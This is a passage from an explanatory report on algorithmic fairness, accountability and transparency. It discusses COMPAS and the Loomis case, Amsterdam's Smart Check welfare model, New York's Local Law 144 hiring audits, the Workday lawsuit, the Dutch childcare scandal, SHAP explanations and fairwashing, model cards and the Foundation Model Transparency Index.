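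A perfect risk score would satisfy both sides' metrics in the COMPAS dispute. But Green cites evidence that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, beyond any bias in arrests. A court using the score would therefore still jail Black defendants at a higher rate, in effect punishing them for disadvantages that others imposed.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. A relational response reduces the difference in risk before the decision, for example through better access to education and housing. A structural response makes the consequences of a high score less severe. At Broward County's false positive rates, if a higher-risk score meant 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white ones 6.9. If it meant three days, the gap would shrink from 6.6 days to 0.7, with the same score and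 error rates. If it brought practical support instead of jail, a false positive might do no harm.

Green accepts that the theorem still holds after a structural reform, but less depends on it. Green also still sees a role for algorithms, such as software that helps states clear old criminal records. Where neither the data nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy, Green would use ordinary parity metrics.

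Some evidence suggests that courts can lower the stakes safely. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Another study that Green cites found that detention prevents crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect. It is harder to say who could carry out these reforms, since a judge cannot improve the local schools. Wang and colleagues leave such objections out of their own case because people who run a particular system can dismiss them as someone else's job.

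### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system with nearly every safeguard that researchers recommend. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job that caseworkers were doing. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) give the details.

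The city began designing the model in 2019. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

Data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. Any application the model scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who made the decision.

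The city also had to choose a parity metric. It decided that wrongly flagged applicants should make up the same share of all applicants in each group, so that groups would bear the burden of needless investigations equally. The first version failed this test:

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
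| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure, but by the city's measure it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who showed roughly the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

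To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. The gap between nationalities in the city's metric nearly disappeared. But the gap between them grew in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and so did a gap the city had not checked, between parents and other applicants.

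In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. Over half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, though some of it may be chance because the pilot was small. Privacy law prevented the reporters from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

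Welfare recipients had objected long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer features and drop age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members were more concerned about low benefits, constant paperwork and the city's distrust of them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because its members feared another scandal.

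The council objected to scoring applicants at all, so no result on the city's metric could have resolved its objection. The city went ahead anyway. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because of the metric, later explaining that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

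### The people whom the model would replace

Amsterdam then went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards this as a choice too, and one that left the old bias in place. The city had measured that bias only because it was building a model to compare with its staff. It has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

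Judges' decisions also look poor. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes evidence that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that judges seem to treat irrelevant details as informative. In their simulations, courts that followed an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

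Those gains depend on judges following the algorithm, which they often do not. Green cites research showing that courts' adoption of risk scores has not reliably reduced crime. Overriding a score is not always a mistake. In a study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. The other judges did not outperform it. Judges also override scores for moral reasons, for example because they consider a young defendant less to blame.

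This evidence is a good reply to anyone who rejects a score as biased or inaccurate and assumes that a judge would do better. It does not address the complaint about what the state owes defendants. A judge who jails someone on a hunch about future crimes is also punishing a crime that has not happened, and can offer the defendant even less explanation. Anyone who objects to punishing people for predicted crimes has to oppose the detention whether a judge or a score makes the prediction.

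### Studying the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation that makes the decisions, its staff and software, and the people it judges. One difficulty is that a model needs a stated objective before training, but officials rarely start with one. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials learn how they weigh values such as liberty and safety only by choosing between actual policies. Narayanan therefore suggests that officials may have to settle on an objective while a model is being developed, when they can see how each version would affect people.

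Researchers could also compare spending on prediction with spending on the service itself. Suppose a city has €100,000 for grants of €1,000. If it spends €40,000 on a model, it can fund 60 grants, and if 90% of them reach people in need, it helps 54 people. If it uses a simple rule that costs nothing, it can fund 100 grants, and even if only 70% reach people in need, it helps 70. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, wider access does more good than better targeting.

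A related change is to predict how a decision would affect each person, so that a college, for example, tutors the students whom tutoring would help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research, which combines machine learning with methods for estimating cause and effect.

Front-line staff are harder to replace than a comparison of accuracy suggests. A caseworker facing an unusual case can reconsider the policy's purpose, whereas a model applies the decision boundary it learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Narayanan imagines software that could explain a decision, correct wrong data, handle some appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person, but judged in 2025 that nobody was close to building it. Until someone does, Narayanan wants predictive tools to inform officials' decisions, not replace the officials.

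## Accountability: audits, liability and the right to appeal

If a caseworker refuses someone a benefit, the claimant can ask for reasons and go to court. But a caseworker who followed a company's risk score may not know the reasons, and the company has no dealings with the claimant. Accountability concerns who must answer for such decisions. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and possibly impose a penalty.

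Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take from this definition four things that any such arrangement has to specify. For the bank in the loan example, they might be:

- **Who must answer:** the bank, the firm that built its model, or a particular executive.
- **For what:** a wrongful refusal, say, or a leak of private data.
- **To whom:** the applicant, a regulator, a court or a journalist.
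- **Under which circumstances:** when the bank owes an explanation, a hearing or a remedy.

The forum also needs a standard for judging the answer and a way to enforce its judgement. A parity metric can provide the standard but nothing else. If a bank publishes its approval rates for each group, but no rate would count as too low or lead to a penalty, the bank has disclosed its rates without being accountable for them.

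### Why nobody steps forward

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She adopted the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. She described four barriers to establishing blame or acting on it, and Cooper and colleagues update each for machine learning.

The first obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands. Many teams work on software, so the person whose decision led to a harm may be hard to find. Machine learning adds people who define the target variable, collect the data, choose the model and monitor it in use. They often start from another company's general-purpose model. If the model then treats one group badly, the supplier may have failed to state its limits, or the buyer may have ignored them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

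The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because every realistic model makes mistakes. If a model detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, its developers can describe any missed tumour as an expected error, even though someone decided that 94% was good enough.

Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability is blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues count Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as an example, because the company pointed to the conflict between fairness measures and to one measure that its score satisfied. The conflict is real, but people still chose which measure to satisfy and what to use the score for.

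The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the results. Some refuse to let independent auditors examine a system because it is a trade secret. Others blame the user, as Tesla has done after accidents involving its Autopilot feature.

Cooper and colleagues suggest audits at every stage of development, professional standards of care, and strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. Strict liability encourages the company best placed to prevent a harm to do so. But a company can pay compensation without answering for its decision or explaining it.

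They also credit fairness researchers with weakening two of the barriers. Computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination as a bug or an unavoidable property of statistics, but came to expect developers to correct it. But that expectation mostly concerns gaps between groups, so a developer who closes them still may not have to answer for the system's purpose.

### A bias audit under New York's Local Law 144

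New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. An audit works as follows:

1. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can therefore fall outside the law.
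2. An independent auditor obtains records of how the tool treated past applicants. These may come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records, the auditor can use "test data" from another source.
3. The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the share selected. For a tool that scores people, it is the share who score above the median.
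4. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, the same calculation as in the four-fifths rule.
5. The employer posts a summary on its website and repeats the audit every year.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 54 men and 46 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 46/54, or 0.85. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. The employer can publish the first figure and does not have to calculate the second.

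The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they do not have to examine age or disability. They also do not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that picked applicants at random could do well in an audit. The law does not require anyone to consider whether the employer should be using such a tool.

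The law gives individual applicants few rights. Employers must tell applicants that a tool is being used and how to request another selection process, but the city's rules do not require employers to provide one. The law gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation or an appeal.

### What employers published and what the city checked

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had audits they could find, although according to an industry report more than 98% of those companies use application-management software, which often includes automated screening.

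The other companies may not have broken the law. Wright and colleagues, who found only 13 different audit reports, use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has decided that its tool is not covered. Some employers had also stopped using the tools, as Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

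In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. But the published ratios are not reliable enough to show how the tools treat people, because in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

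To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of ratios that the missing data allowed. If x applicants are of unknown race, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x).

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the highest rate for any group is 45%. The published ratio is 0.89. If another 50 applicants are of unknown race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 (if all 50 are Black and were rejected) to 1.33 (if all 50 are Black and were selected). Calculated this way, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

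The source of the data was often a problem too. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real people. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses, so a reader could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from each employer. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for most applicants.

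For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reached a similar conclusion about enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but operators at the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In Bovens's terms, New York had chosen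 an actor and a form of disclosure, but its forum was barely working.

### Disparities hidden in the average

Better enforcement would not fix a flaw in the calculation itself. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. It gave the researchers its data and had no right to edit or block their findings.

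Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a job from random people in its database, and recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The target variable is therefore resemblance to current staff, which is a good proxy for merit only if the employer chose its staff well and the games measure something relevant to the job. Bommasani and colleagues could not check either condition.

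They first pooled all the positions, as earlier research by pymetrics had done, and every group passed the four-fifths rule. They then examined each position separately, because American guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed the rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

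| Applicants | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

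Pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact within each job. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job and another 100 from each apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 60 people from group A and 30 from group B for finance, and 30 from group A and 60 from group B for the warehouse. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is exactly 1 because the tool recommends 90 of 200 people in each group. The real data were less symmetrical. Black applicants did worse overall, and very few positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

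This matters for Local Law 144 because the city's worked example appears to merge data across positions and even employers. An auditor who follows it could report good ratios for a tool that fails the four-fifths rule in one job out of ten. The study also shows the limits of building parity into a model. pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers who inspected seven of its models confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

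When many employers use one vendor, the same person may be rejected everywhere, which no audit of a single employer could detect. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this second problem and found that 4% of the applicants who applied to ten positions got no recommendation at all, more than chance would produce. They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, where the pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

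They also simulated how 939 of the applicants would have fared with 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But people who applied to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This is a new form of the problem of many hands, because each employer made only one of the decisions that kept the person out of work. Discrimination law offers no remedy unless the rejections are linked to a protected trait.

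The evidence is limited because only about 40% of applicants gave their race, the data come from one vendor and end in 2022, and the researchers do not know whom the employers finally hired. An employer could still defend a tool with adverse impact as job-related, but would need evidence that the tool works, which a New York audit does not have to provide.

### Suing the vendor

Plaintiffs can demand that evidence through a lawsuit. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, a large supplier of human-resources software. Dunham reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that Mobley had been turned down for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's software, and that he alleged discrimination by race, age and disability.

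Workday's clients make the hiring decisions, so the court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue Workday. In July 2024 the judge ruled that he could proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers, because it performs screening that they would otherwise do themselves. This addresses the problems of many hands and ownership without liability, since a vendor can no longer assume that only its customers will be sued. The ruling did not find that the software discriminates.

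In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim against Workday to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Other plaintiffs have joined, and the case now includes claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could be liable under that law.

Employers also face legal risk. Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, told Dunham that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", but added that it probably depends on the vendor. If Mobley succeeds, both employers and vendors could be liable.

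Litigation has its own weaknesses as a form of accountability. Three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the software treated him unfairly. Most rejected applicants never learn that software screened them out, and few could afford to find out why. Even if a plaintiff wins, the employer may only have to pursue the same aims in a less discriminatory way.

### Where the law is heading

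In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Workers can still sue under Title VII, but they lose the help of an agency that can investigate, which matters most when the evidence is inside a vendor's software. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's long-term effect on employment law unclear.

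State law has become more important. California's civil-rights regulator adopted rules in 2025 that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Employers there must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring.

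The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems without requiring anyone to prove harm first. It classifies systems for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers who use the systems must assign competent staff to oversee them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

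The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for such systems until as late as December 2027, to allow time for technical standards. The right to an explanation goes further than Local Law 144 because it belongs to each individual, regardless of how their group fared.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

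The Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents shows why an individual right matters. For years it paid parents a childcare allowance and pursued suspected fraud harshly. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which claims staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

A parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or not paying a small part of the childcare costs, could have to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

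A comparison between groups might have exposed part of this by showing that the model selected non-citizens for investigation more often, which was a serious wrong. But suppose the authority had removed nationality from the model and equalised every rate, so that 2% of citizens and 2% of non-citizens received a demand for €30,000 over a missing signature. An auditor would find parity even though every demand was unjust.

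Those parents needed other protections. With an explanation, a parent could have seen which document was missing and supplied it. With an effective appeal, someone with authority could have suspended debt collection during the review, corrected the error, and considered whether the penalty was proportionate. These protections can help one person without anyone knowing how other people fared. Many similar complaints can also reveal a bad rule.

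A right to appeal does not protect people from an unfair rule if the court checks only whether officials followed it. Many Dutch parents went to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment of childcare benefits, so parents lost even when they had made only a trivial mistake.

### Who can change a product's goal

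Audits, lawsuits and appeals all come after the system is built. Employees could raise the same objections earlier if the company gave them the power to act. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns.

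Studies show that companies have made progress in addressing bias. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident, and few companies had any process to test for it. Since 2023, studies have described dedicated staff, regular fairness tests and formal documentation. Passi and Barocas had found that companies neglected fairness when defining the problem, but some recent studies report teams considering it at that stage.

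The review's findings suggest that responsible-AI staff can rarely change a product's goal, though the review does not identify who can. These staff often work within timelines and budgets that product teams set. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and managers often resist it when it would cost money or delay a launch. Companies usually consult users only after settling the main features, so users can report faults but have little say in the product's purpose. Few companies have review boards that could challenge a project, and those boards often lack clear authority.

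Most of this evidence comes from interviews, largely with people in the United States and Europe, and few of the studies cover generative AI. Interviewees may also exaggerate the obstacles they face. Even so, the same complaint recurs across companies, jobs and years.

Employees told researchers that they win support by pointing to legal risk, customer demand or the company's reputation. Deng and colleagues warn that companies can respond to legal pressure with "symbolic compliance", creating committees and paperwork that leave their decisions unchanged. They recommend that regulators ask companies to justify the trade-offs they made and show how they acted on the risks they found. A company selling a hiring tool would then have to report its impact ratios and also explain why resemblance to current staff was a good reason to recommend someone.

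## Transparency: what is disclosed and what stays hidden

A company that has to justify recommending people who resemble its current staff must disclose what its tool is for. Most disclosure about automated decisions covers something else. A bank that lends by score could reveal four things:

- **How the model reached an output:** which details raised or lowered an applicant's score.
- **What data it learned from:** whose loans, and from which years.
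- **How well it performs by group:** for example, its error rates for A and B.
- **What it was built to achieve:** the target variable, the objective, the threshold and the reasons for choosing them.

The bank could disclose the first three in full without mentioning that it set the threshold to maximise its profit.

Research has concentrated on those three. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) observes that much of the work on AI transparency is about explainability, which means making a model's workings understandable. It describes most of this work as too technical for lay people, limited to the inside of the model and disconnected from any chance to change things. The paper also cites Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who listed the public purpose of a government algorithm among the facts that remain obscure. Researchers have designed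 standard forms that developers can fill in to describe data and performance.

### How a Shapley explanation works

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned it into SHAP, a popular explanation method. When SHAP is used to explain an applicant's score, the team members are the applicant's details, and the winnings are the difference between that score and the average.

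Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debts. It predicts a 70% chance of repayment on average, and 65% for one particular applicant.

1. Find the average prediction when only one detail is known. Keep the applicant's income, fill in the debts from other people's records, and average the scores. Say this gives 80%. Doing the same with only the debts known gives 50%.
2. Add the details one at a time, in every order. If income comes first, it adds 10 points (70 to 80) and the debts then subtract 15 (80 to 65). If the debts come first, they subtract 20 (70 to 50) and income then adds 15 (50 to 65).
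3. Average each detail's effect over the two orders. Income gets +12.5 and debts get −17.5.

The two values add up to −5, the gap between this applicant and the average. In general, let v(S) be the average prediction when the set of details S is known. The Shapley value of detail i is the average of v(S with i added) − v(S) over all orders, where S contains the details that come before i. Ten details can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software often estimates the average from a sample of orders.

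The bank can now tell the applicant that debts hurt the score more than income helped it, which is useful if the record of those debts is wrong. But the bank refused the loan because its threshold is 80%. If it lowered the threshold to 60%, the applicant would get the loan and both Shapley values would stay the same. The values also don't explain why the bank predicts repayment within three years instead of five.

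An explanation of a decision can sometimes hint at what the system was built to do. If the late-fee lender told an applicant that a spotless payment record had lowered their score, the applicant might guess that the lender wanted borrowers who pay late.

### Explanations that make a model look fair

Even an accurate explanation can hide unfairness. The bank in the earlier example scores people only by district, and everyone in group B lives in the same one. If we add group membership to the list of details and calculate its Shapley value by the steps above, we get zero, because changing a person's group while keeping their district the same never changes the score. A reader could conclude that group made no difference, although the bank refuses everyone in B.

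A dishonest company can hide a model's use of race from the software meant to explain its decisions. SHAP's first step is to score invented applicants, made by mixing one person's details with another's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a program to recognise these mixtures and send them to a harmless model, while real people went to a model that decided by race. In tests on the COMPAS data, the explanations often attributed the decisions to an irrelevant detail instead of race. The trick worked better against LIME, which also relies on invented inputs, than against SHAP.

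In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described one form of a practice they called "fairwashing". Many simple sets of rules can imitate an unfair model reasonably closely, so a company can search for one that treats groups more equally than the real model does and present it as the explanation of the model's decisions.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and they do not show how often companies use such tricks. An auditor could catch both by comparing the system's real decisions across groups, so a parity metric is sometimes more informative than an explanation. A rejected applicant who receives only the explanation has nothing to compare it with.

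### Model cards and datasheets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. These short documents state a model's intended use and report its test results separately for different groups.

Developers fill in these forms unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers completed the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned limitations, safety, or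 bias and fairness, but few described them in depth. The two studies differ on evaluation, perhaps because the second sample was so small, but both found little about limitations.

The second study sorted its findings into eleven categories. The two closest to an objective are "intended use" and "out-of-scope use", which cover what a buyer should and shouldn't use the model for. A developer can fill in both without explaining why the model predicts what it does.

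Better documentation may lead to more downloads. In the 2024 study, researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. That gives developers a reason to write a card, though not necessarily to be frank about a model's faults.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

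Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, university researchers have scored the companies that build them on 100 yes-or-no transparency indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and companies could then dispute the results. The last two columns show the share of indicators each company met on how it acquired its training data and on its rules for users.

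| Company | Score out of 100 | Data acquisition | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 100% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 80% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 60% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 40% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 60% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 60% |
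| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 60% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 60% |

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. But the researchers had made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, so the fall does not measure how much less transparent the companies became.

Some companies have started disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30%.

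IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues infer that secrecy about these resources is largely a company's choice. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their data, but IBM still disclosed its sources.

The index covers objectives only in a narrow sense. One indicator concerns what a model learns to do at each stage of training, such as predicting the next word. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven of the 13 listed the abilities they had trained for. All 13 state what users may do with their models, and some also publish rules for how the models should behave. A company can disclose all of this without explaining why it is building the model or who should benefit.

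### Sentenced with a secret formula

Secrecy can raise a question of due process, a defendant's constitutional right to a fair legal procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score at sentencing when the tool's maker kept the formula secret.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

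Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe calculated it. The court unanimously rejected his appeal, reasoning that he had seen the scores and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which gave his number of past arrests as 12. He could dispute that number, but without the formula he could not find out how much 12 arrests added to his score or argue that they should add less.

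The two sides in court disagreed even about how COMPAS took sex into account. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused, over Abrahamson's objection. She also cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds in Wisconsin, the state could have used a public formula with little loss of accuracy.

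The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Every report must also carry warnings that touch on all four kinds of disclosure: Northpointe keeps the weights secret; the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin; some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk; and its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

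The report on Loomis disclosed that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", but the prosecutor still told the judge to use them when choosing the sentence. As the court explained, a sentence can also serve to deter, rehabilitate or punish according to blame, and a prediction of reoffending is a poor guide to how much punishment someone deserves. Publishing the formula would have let Loomis test the prediction, but it would not have shown whether the judge should use it in sentencing him.

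The case is an imperfect test of the harm secrecy causes, because the trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

### The "main parameters" of recommender systems

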